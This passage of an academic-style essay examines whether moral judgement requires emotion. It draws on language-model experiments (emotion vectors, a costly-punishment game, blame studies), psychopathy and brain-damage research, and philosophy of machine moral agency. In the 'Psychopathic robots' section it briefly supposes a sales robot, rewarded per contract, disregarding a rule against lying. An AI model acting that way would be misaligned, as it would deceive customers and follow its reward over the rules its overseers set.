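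The clearest case is remorse, which made most models more lenient even though it is a negative emotion. It had the same effect on all four people. Pride is pleasant, but it often made models harsher. We would expect this from Prinz's account of emotions about emotions, since people are angrier with a wrongdoer who isn't sorry. The models seem to have learned this from human writing, which has many villains who never repent and many sinners who are forgiven.

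Researchers could match the smell experiments more closely by strengthening the "disgusted" vector while a model rates a congressman who takes bribes. Nothing in the story would suggest that anyone was disgusted. Even this might not work, because the vectors can represent any character's emotions, so the model might treat the congressman as the disgusted one. Researchers could reduce that risk by adding the vector only while the model writes its verdict, not while it reads the story.

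### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would give something up to punish unfairness towards somebody else. In each round of their game, one player divided 30 points between himself and a partner, who had to accept. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, ranging from 16–14 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points could then do nothing, or reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of her own points, which varied from 0 to 9 across the 60 rounds.

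The main experiment compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each model played the game 1,017 times, and each run counted as one "agent", for a total of 4,068. The prompt for each run described the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human participants. People and agents rated emotional pleasantness and intensity from −100 to +100 after seeing the split and again after deciding.

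All four models reported more negative emotions about unfair splits than people did, and punished more. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly treated any unequal split as deserving punishment. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split changed from 15/15 to 16/14, then stayed high. They were also less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

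The less pleasant the emotion o3-mini reported, the more often it punished unfair splits, with a correlation of −0.73 after allowing for cost. In people the correlation was only −0.19. But a model's emotion rating and its choice to punish may just be two expressions of the same judgement. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking the models about emotions. The models punished less, so asking about emotions had increased punishment. People also punished more after reporting their emotions than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, though the difference was small (*d* = 0.19).

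The result doesn't justify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an emotional state guides the models' decisions, or their claim to have ruled out a pattern merely inherited from the training text. Everything a model has already written affects what it writes next. In human stories, people who say they are outraged tend to act on it, so a model that has written about a strong negative emotion will probably go on to write a decision that matches it. To show that an internal state was responsible, researchers would have to measure or change the models' activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in Claude.

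The weak effect of cost can also be explained by the models having nothing to spend their points on, whereas each point was worth money to the people, if only 0.01 yuan. A person who pays 9 of her 10 points to punish a stranger's unfairness gives up money she could have kept, while a model only writes that it is paying. Its choice to punish is therefore much weaker evidence of a moral emotion than that of a six-year-old who gives up her own sweets to punish a child who was unfair to someone else.

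### Accidents and excuses

The dividers in this game always acted on purpose and had no excuse. A model that has learned to blame as people do should also treat Tom, the boy who broke a cup, differently depending on whether he threw it, carried it carelessly or dropped it when his sister opened the door into him.

In 2023, Allen Nie and colleagues tested models on stories from 24 cognitive science papers, in which psychologists had varied features like these. Newer models agreed with people's overall verdicts more often than older ones. But when the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed, they found that the models weighed the features quite differently from people. In 2024, Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight psychological experiments on moral and legal judgement with four models. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but the models tended to exaggerate effects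 found in people and to vary less in their answers than people did. The all-or-nothing punishers in *Outraged AI* look like another example of this.

All these models are now old, and later ones may do better. But the studies show why agreement with human verdicts isn't enough. Suppose a model has learned only that people blame others for what they do on purpose. It will give the usual answers about the thrown cup and the door, but go wrong when Tom ignores his father's instruction to use a tray, because people blame negligence even when nobody intended the harm. If a test contains few such stories, the model will get a high score without understanding negligence. Testers need to change one feature at a time, such as whether there was a tray, and check that the model's blame changes as much as people's does.

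### Whose verdicts

People on Yasawa, in Fiji, make less allowance for accidents when they blame someone than Americans do. If a model is trained mostly on English text, its training data will contain far more American judgments of blame than Yasawan ones. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT models' answers to psychological questions were most like those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the models' (a correlation of −0.70).

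A model may also agree with some people within a country more than others. Saim and Jiang cite a 2026 study by Giuseppe Russo and colleagues in which models relied on a narrower range of moral values than people did, and matched human judgements much less well where people disagreed. This makes sense if a model tends to give the most common answer. That answer represents nearly everybody when 95% of people condemn an act, but leaves out almost half of them when 55% do. For example, students at elite universities and poorer people disagreed about the man and the chicken, so a single confident verdict from a model would misrepresent one of the groups.

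A model can also produce verdicts that it doesn't give by default. In *Outraged AI*, agents behaved more like the human participants when the prompt described a particular person. So pretraining seems to leave a model able to imitate many people's ways of condemning, and the prompt and post-training affect which one appears. Post-training may matter most for outright wrongdoing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences were much the same before and after post-training, except that it preferred harmful and dishonest tasks less afterwards.

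### What text learning shows about nativism

Dwyer argues from the poverty of the stimulus that children know more about moral rules than their experience could have taught them. Language models seem to be a counterexample. They start without any moral rules and learn by a method that works equally well for recipes and computer code, yet they come to rate most reasonable claims above unreasonable ones and to treat remorse as a reason for leniency. So human text contains enough information for a general-purpose learner to extract a good deal of moral judgement. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a learner without an inborn moral faculty could not learn moral distinctions from any amount of evidence.

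But Dwyer's argument is about how much evidence a *child* has. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the table, learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A child who hears 10 million words a year, a generous estimate, has heard 30 million by her third birthday. The model therefore had several hundred thousand times as much language to learn from, yet an added emotion still reversed its ordering of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to a fifth of cases.

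The text that models learn from also includes moral verdicts. On the forum that Saim and Jiang drew on, people describe what they did and strangers tell them whether they were in the wrong, often with reasons. Novels, court reports and advice columns also describe what people did and judge it. Toddlers get far less explicit instruction, so a model trained on millions of explained verdicts can't show that a child could learn to make moral judgments without them.

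Even if a model learned morality from a realistic amount of text, that wouldn't prove that people learn it the same way. A language model can learn from books that people dislike bitter tastes, although newborn babies dislike them without being taught. The books reflect an aversion their writers already had. If people are born prepared to condemn cheating, their writing will reflect that too, and a model can learn the pattern from the text without having any such preparation.

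The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because a child also has evidence that text can only describe, such as the scream of another child she has bitten and the look on her mother's face. If Prinz is right that children learn mostly from such experiences, we can infer little about what a child needs from the fact that a model needs trillions of words.

A fairer test would be to train a small model on about 30 million words of speech that young children actually hear. Researchers would remove direct verdicts, such as "hitting is naughty", then test whether the model treats hitting and wearing pyjamas to school as different kinds of wrong, including in stories unlike any it had seen. If it did, Dwyer would have to give up the claim that children's evidence is too poor, at least for this distinction. If it didn't, that would not establish her claim, because the model would have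 lacked the screams and angry faces that children hear and see. Video from cameras worn on children's heads would supply some of these, but not the experience of being bitten.

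## Whether moral judgement requires feeling

A language model can write that biting is wrong and explain why, but philosophers disagree about whether a system that feels nothing could judge that biting is wrong. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion, while rationalists hold that it is a belief, which someone could in principle reach without feeling anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) points out that sentimentalism covers several independent claims. Haidt mainly defends the causal claim that people come to think acts are wrong because of quick flashes of feeling. Prinz adds a claim about what a moral judgement is. In his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to have a moral sentiment against it, so somebody who could never feel angry with a thief or guilty about a theft could not think that stealing is wrong, even if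 she said it was.

### Rage and guilt

Prinz has a conceptual argument that moral judgement requires feeling. A man can be certain that a lie would make everybody happier and still believe that it isn't morally good. He can also be certain that it would be self-defeating if everyone told such lies, which is roughly Kant's test, and still believe that there is nothing wrong with it. Prinz thinks that for any account of moral judgement that leaves out emotion, someone could likewise meet its conditions without making the moral judgement. But if a woman is enraged with her brother for telling the lie and would feel guilty if she had told it herself, Prinz's intuition is that she thereby believes it was wrong, even if she is mistaken about the lie or later changes her mind.

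Some feelings outlast the beliefs they came with, though. Ruth grew up in a family that forbade work on Sundays. She now thinks the rule is baseless, but she still feels guilty when she answers emails on a Sunday and angry when her neighbour mows his lawn. Prinz would have to say that part of her still thinks Sunday work is wrong. That may well be true, but her considered view that mowing on a Sunday is all right is also a moral view, and it doesn't seem to consist in guilt or anger.

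In the opposite case, an argument convinces a man that he ought to give away a tenth of his income. He gives nothing, feels no guilt and isn't angry with others who give nothing. A rationalist will say the man believes he is acting wrongly and doesn't care. Prinz can say the man has only learned to repeat a conclusion. Intuitions about such cases differ, so both sides have looked for real people who lack the relevant emotions.

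### Psychopaths

Psychopaths feel little guilt or empathy. Prinz quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote in 1941 that they "say the words, but they cannot understand". In 1995, James Blair tested this by telling psychopaths and non-psychopaths stories about moral and conventional breaches. He asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was and whether it would be all right if somebody in authority allowed it. The non-psychopaths answered differently for moral and conventional breaches on all three questions, but the psychopaths made no significant distinction on any of them.

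Prinz takes the result to show that psychopaths regard moral rules as mere conventions, because they lack the emotions that moral judgements depend on. But Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, and Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, both report that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to make the opposite mistake and treat conventions as moral rules. They tended to say that even breaches of convention, such as talking in class, would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In a follow-up study, Blair and his colleagues found that psychopaths rated moral breaches as more serious than conventional ones, but still made no distinction on the other two questions.

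*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) tested whether 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy could tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Offenders who hope for release have a reason to call everything wrong, so participants had to sort the acts into the two categories and could not put them all in one. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some features of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

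The forced choice also has a weakness, because it can show only that an offender knows which acts other people regard as moral wrongs, and Prinz never denied that psychopaths can learn this. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that tried to separate people's own moral standards from their understanding of society's by asking some people whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits were related to both.

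Psychopathy is also not a single deficit. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four groups of traits in the standard checklist were related in contrasting ways to people's answers to moral dilemmas, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without caring about anyone's distress. The study asked ordinary volunteers about physical harm and emotional distress separately, and found a link between psychopathic traits and moral judgement.

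Eggers has a more basic objection to Prinz's use of Blair's results. When a psychopath says that hitting is no more serious than talking in class, he is comparing two acts morally. Most people would count the usual answer, that hitting is worse, as a moral judgement, so they should count the psychopath's answer as one too. His answer therefore can't be evidence that he makes no moral judgements, and at most shows that he makes strange ones.

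### Patients with frontal damage

Some people lose much of their social emotion as adults, after a normal upbringing. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps to generate emotions. The damage came from ruptured aneurysms in four patients and tumour surgery in two. Their skin responded abnormally little to emotional pictures, and a psychologist who didn't know the hypothesis rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their intellect was largely intact, with IQs from 84 to 143.

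The patients answered yes or no to 50 scenarios, each ending in a question like "Would you … in order to …?" Twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage in other parts of the brain did the same. "Personal" scenarios involved directly harming somebody, and a separate group of people had rated them much more emotional than "impersonal" ones (5.9 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

| Scenarios | Number | Example | How the patients answered |
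|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | – | Much like the other groups |
| Impersonal | 11 | Divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | Much like the other groups |
| Personal, easy | 8 | Abandon your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no to all eight |
| Personal, hard | 13 | Smother your baby to save a number of other people | Yes more often than either group, in every scenario |

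For the hard scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If 40% of healthy people said yes to a scenario, about 76% of patients would say yes at 4.7 times the odds.

If emotions only followed moral judgements, losing them should not have changed the patients' judgements. Koenigs and colleagues therefore conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgements about a limited set of dilemmas. But the patients rejected the proposed action in every easy scenario, even though these scenarios were just as emotional as the hard ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving more lives rather than fewer. In the easy scenarios, those rules agree with what most people feel. In the hard ones, a patient who feels little horror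 at smothering a baby has less to weigh against the number of lives saved.

The question "Would you?" asks what participants would decide to do, not what they judge to be right. Eggers complains that researchers in this field often confuse the two. A healthy participant could think that smothering the baby was right and still answer no, because he knew he couldn't go through with it. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore lie in what they could bring themselves to do.

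The finding doesn't seem to be limited to these six people. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies in which other patients with frontal damage, including people with head injuries and one form of dementia, also made more utilitarian choices. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients rejected harm more often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

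It is less clear that a lack of emotion explains the frontal patients' choices. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, such patients also judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by their outcomes rather than by what the person intended. They may have trouble with anything they can't see in front of them, including other people's intentions and the future consequences of their own acts. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that these patients are unusually likely to reject low offers in the ultimatum game, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. Koenigs and colleagues answer that a low offer is a personal provocation, whereas the dilemmas concern other people. If so, the patients can still get angry on their own behalf and have lost mainly the emotions that Haidt calls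 moral.

### Whether emotion is enough

Prinz also argues that emotion is sufficient for moral judgement. He concludes that moral judgements consist of emotions, because he thinks this best explains both facts. Eggers distinguishes two versions of the sufficiency claim. The strong version is that a person cannot have certain emotions without making a moral judgement. The weak version is that emotions can alter the moral judgements people make.

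The best evidence for the strong version comes from people who condemned Julie and Mark but couldn't say why. Eggers doubts that many of them had run out of reasons. One participant, when reminded that the siblings had used two kinds of contraception, replied that the safest sex is abstinence, and so apparently still thought pregnancy was a risk. Others may have stuck to their verdict because they felt tricked. The interviewers also counted only what people said when asked for a verdict, so the study can't show that revulsion was already a judgement before anyone asked.

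The weak version rests largely on experiments with smells and bitter drinks, whose results later experiments failed to reproduce. Eggers assumes for the sake of argument that the weak version is true. Fear can make someone think a plane crash is more likely, but that belief isn't a kind of fear. Disgust might likewise make someone think a bribe is worse without the judgement being a kind of disgust. If disgust causes the judgement, the two would seem to be different things. Prinz could reply that the smell causes one emotion, which then strengthens a second emotion towards the bribe, and that this second emotion is the judgement. But the experiments don't show this, because their results fit equally well with the judgement being a belief about the bribe.

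Eggers thinks moral judgements are beliefs about which desires or feelings would be justified. This explains why emotions influence them. Someone who feels sick at the thought of incest has some evidence that revulsion is appropriate, much as someone who laughs at a joke has some evidence that it is funny. On this view, Ruth can also believe that her guilt about Sundays is unjustified while she feels it.

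Sentimentalists don't have to rely on the evidence about odd smells, however. May makes a similar objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article replies that the more important evidence is that people condemn the things that would upset them anyway. Apes also get angry when others mistreat them. If moral judgement came from reason alone, it would be a coincidence that people condemned the same things that upset them. David Hume, the best-known sentimentalist of the eighteenth century, accepted that people often need a great deal of reasoning to get the facts straight, but he thought they still needed a feeling to reach a verdict.

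### Learning a concept and using it

The frontal patients had decades of ordinary emotion before their injuries, so sentimentalists can accept that they still know right from wrong. A woman who loses her sight at fifty still knows that ripe strawberries are red, but she learned the concept of red by seeing. Similarly, people may need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness, but not every time they apply it.

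Evidence on whether moral judgement requires feeling has to come from people whose emotions were abnormal from early childhood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with frontal brain damage from infancy. Both stole and were violent, and when they reasoned about social dilemmas they considered only what would happen to themselves. Patients injured as adults, by contrast, usually still know the rules. Eggers considers this the strongest evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, but not strong enough. There were only two patients, and they may have failed to learn the rules because they were also bad at planning and at learning from the consequences of their actions.

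Psychopaths should be a good test too, since their emotional problems usually begin early. If the offenders in the forced-choice study really grasped the difference between moral and conventional wrongs, emotion can't be necessary for learning it in the way that sight is necessary for learning what red looks like. But a colour-blind man can learn from other people that strawberries are red, and he will pass any test that uses familiar objects. He will make mistakes when sorting unfamiliar fruit by colour. The study used familiar wrongs, so its results can't show whether the offenders grasped the difference or had just learned from other people which wrongs count as moral.

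A language model might depend on emotion indirectly, because it learned to write about wrongness from people who had felt anger and guilt. Even if a community without feelings would never have developed moral concepts, a member of our community who lacked feelings could perhaps still learn them. Testing how well a language model has learned them would require cases that differ from anything in its training text.

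### Emotions as perceptions of the body

Prinz also set out a theory of what emotions are in a 2004 book. It builds on the psychologist William James, who argued in 1884 that we feel afraid because we tremble, rather than the other way round. When a walker sees a bear, her heart speeds up, her breathing changes and her muscles tense. Her brain registers these changes, and Prinz holds that this perception is her fear.

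Fear is about danger, even though it involves perceiving a racing heart. Prinz's explanation is that this perception represents danger because its function is to register danger. Similarly, a smoke alarm detects particles in the air, but its beep means fire because the alarm is there to detect fire. Learning can give an existing bodily response a new meaning, which is how Prinz thinks sadness can turn into guilt.

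If a moral judgement consists in a sentiment, a sentiment is a disposition to have certain emotions, and those emotions are perceptions of bodily change, then a system with no body to perceive cannot make moral judgements. On this view, a language model in a data centre could not be appalled, even if it wrote that it was, because it has nothing like a heartbeat to perceive.

This doesn't rule out every machine. A soft robot of the kind that Man and Damasio proposed would at least have a body to monitor. People with high spinal injuries also complicate the argument, because they lose much of the feedback from their bodies, yet many report strong emotions. Prinz allows that the brain can sometimes respond as if the body had changed when it hasn't. If an imitated bodily signal is enough in a person, a simulated body might be enough in a program. Prinz could answer that the brain's imitation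 counts only because it copies signals from a real body, but he would need to explain why that origin matters.

Many psychologists reject the theory. Guilt, shame and indignation don't seem to have clearly different bodily patterns, and a person usually tells them apart by what she is thinking about. If emotions are partly evaluations of a situation, the lack of a body is a weaker reason to deny that a machine has them.

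### Psychopathic robots

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that a robot that only followed moral rules would be dangerous in the same way as a psychopath who knew the rules and felt nothing. But he didn't think that builders had to give robots real emotions. We treat other people as moral beings on the basis of their faces, voices and behaviour, without ever observing their feelings directly. If a robot could learn to produce the same appearances well enough, he thought, it might take part in our moral life as a "quasi-moral" being.

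The comparison between an unfeeling robot and a psychopath is only partly right. A psychopath wants money, status or excitement, and knowing the rules does little to restrain him. A robot that felt nothing wouldn't be greedy or bored, so it might have no such motive to break its rules. The danger would come from whatever else its builders had trained it to pursue. A sales robot rewarded for every contract might disregard a rule against lying as a psychopath would, even though it wanted nothing for itself.

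The appeal to appearances is also hard to reconcile with the comparison with psychopaths. Some psychopaths are very good at looking sorry, which makes them more dangerous. People rely on a tearful face because it is usually a fair guide to what someone will do next. If a parole board learned that a prisoner had rehearsed his tears, it would stop relying on them and look at how he had behaved when he thought nobody was watching. With a machine, researchers can sometimes go further and examine or alter the internal states that affect its behaviour, as they have with emotion representations in language models.

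### Sentience and function

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient, meaning that nothing feels good or bad to them. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She thinks one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, values are only items on a list with a number attached for a system that feels nothing, and a being that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons.

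A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still be decent. They know other kinds of suffering, such as grief and humiliation, so Véliz's argument depends only on the claim that a moral agent must have suffered in some way. That claim is plausible, because a person who had never suffered would probably find it hard to see why other people's suffering matters.

A functionalist would answer that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, guilt is whatever state arises when an agent recognises that it has done wrong, and leads it to admit the fact, make amends and avoid doing the same again. A machine with such a state would have guilt in the only sense that matters for its conduct. Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor is much too simple to qualify, because its variable only disables weapons, but a better design might. The functionalist can also argue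 that if adding the missing feeling would change what the machine did, then the machine's state doesn't yet have all the right effects. If the feeling would change nothing, it is hard to see how it could make the machine's decisions better. Véliz can reply that moral agency also depends on an agent's reasons for acting, and that a zombie has no real reasons because nothing matters to it, even if it behaves as though the victim's pain did.

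Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, takes a middle position. She thinks agency comes in degrees, which depend on how intelligent a system is and how far it can operate without outside intervention. A chess program is already a modest kind of agent, since it pursues a goal intelligently and its programmers can't predict its moves. A system becomes a moral agent in a functional sense if it can also recognise morally relevant facts as such and base its decisions on them. One of her examples is a chatbot that detects when a user is in a mental crisis and offers help.

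She doesn't think such a system is a full moral agent, because it lacks consciousness and can't reflect critically. She also says that artificial agents so far feel neither compassion nor guilt. On her account, the chatbot's status also depends on humans interpreting its output, so if it kept running after the last human died, it would no longer be a moral agent. The last human alive would still be a moral agent. A stricter functionalist would disagree about the chatbot, since its internal states would have the same causes and effects as before.

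### Verdicts, motives and blame

A robot working nights in a nursing home might be able to tell that leaving a patient in wet sheets is wrong. It might also change the sheets for that reason. If it leaves them until morning, the patient's daughter may blame it. Judging that something is wrong, acting on that judgement and being blamed are separate things, and arguments about one often don't apply to the others.

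The evidence from psychopaths and brain damage mainly concerns whether people can give acceptable moral verdicts. People with badly reduced emotions seem to manage this in familiar cases, so there is little reason to think a machine would need feelings to do the same. The answers from patients with frontal damage suggest that this may not hold in harder cases, where the rules conflict and most people are guided partly by horror. A machine without horror might still give the usual answers if it had learned them from people who feel it. Prinz can deny that any of these answers is a real moral judgement, but a correct answer would still be enough to help the patient in the wet sheets.

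Psychopaths seem to be worst at *being moved by a verdict*, so Coeckelbergh's comparison with them applies to this ability. Guilt and sympathy do much to make people act on their moral verdicts, and anyone who lost them would need a substitute. A machine's builder can try to connect its verdicts to its actions directly, or train it until its actions usually match its verdicts. The functionalist's argument is strongest here, because the test is whether the robot changes the sheets. The robot needs some state that gives the patient's discomfort priority over its other goals, even when nobody will check, but nothing in the evidence shows that it must feel that state.

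Misselhorn discusses a case in which feeling may matter more. A soldier who comes across an enemy bathing naked may legally shoot him, but some soldiers can't bring themselves to do it, because they suddenly see a fellow human being. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that this capacity for mercy is valuable in itself and that a machine would fire. A programmer could add a rule about naked soldiers, but the soldiers who held their fire had no such rule, and their feeling drew their attention to something the rules had left out. Misselhorn objects that mercy isn't always right, as when a police officer pities a bank robber and lets him keep his hostage.

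Véliz's argument is most convincing about what makes something a fit target of blame. Levy similarly argues that if a psychopath knows the rules but doesn't appreciate what it is like to be hurt, he does something less bad when he hurts people than an ordinary person does, and so deserves less than full blame. A machine that felt nothing would deserve full blame even less. People blame a wrongdoer partly so that he will recognise what he has done and feel sorry. If the robot in the nursing home can't feel sorry, the daughter can demand that somebody repair or replace it, but it isn't a fit target for her resentment.

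Misselhorn agrees that artificial agents aren't responsible for what they do, and she regards agency without responsibility as their distinguishing feature. This creates a problem that the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised about autonomous weapons. If a weapon kills civilians and nobody intended, foresaw or could have prevented the deaths, there may be no one to blame. Arkin tries to avoid this by requiring a human operator to enter a name and duty number to accept responsibility before a mission. Misselhorn doubts that this works. The operator may have to rely on information from the machine itself, and nobody can watch a screen attentively for hours and then intervene within seconds. Accepting responsibility beforehand doesn't give the operator the knowledge and control that would make blame fair.

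### Where an emotion came from and whether anyone feels it

The dispute about innateness doesn't settle whether moral judgement requires feeling, because each side includes both sentimentalists and rationalists. Among nativists, Haidt thinks that feelings prepared by evolution drive moral judgement, while Mikhail thinks that the moral faculty works by analysis and not by feeling. Among those who think morality is learned, Prinz gives feeling an even larger role than Haidt does, while Nichols now thinks that children learn moral rules without emotion playing the main part.

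The origin of a response doesn't show whether it is felt. A man who first learns at thirty to feel guilty about eating meat may lie awake over it, but he has never felt his pupils narrow in bright light, though they have done so since he was a baby. The same is true of machines. Arkin and Ulam built guilt into their robot, and hardly anyone thinks the robot feels it. Claude's "guilty" vector came from training on human writing, much as some human guilt comes from upbringing, but this doesn't make it any more likely to be felt. To decide whether it is, we would need to know what the state does in the model and which theory of feeling is correct, and we couldn't learn either from a complete record of how the model acquired it.
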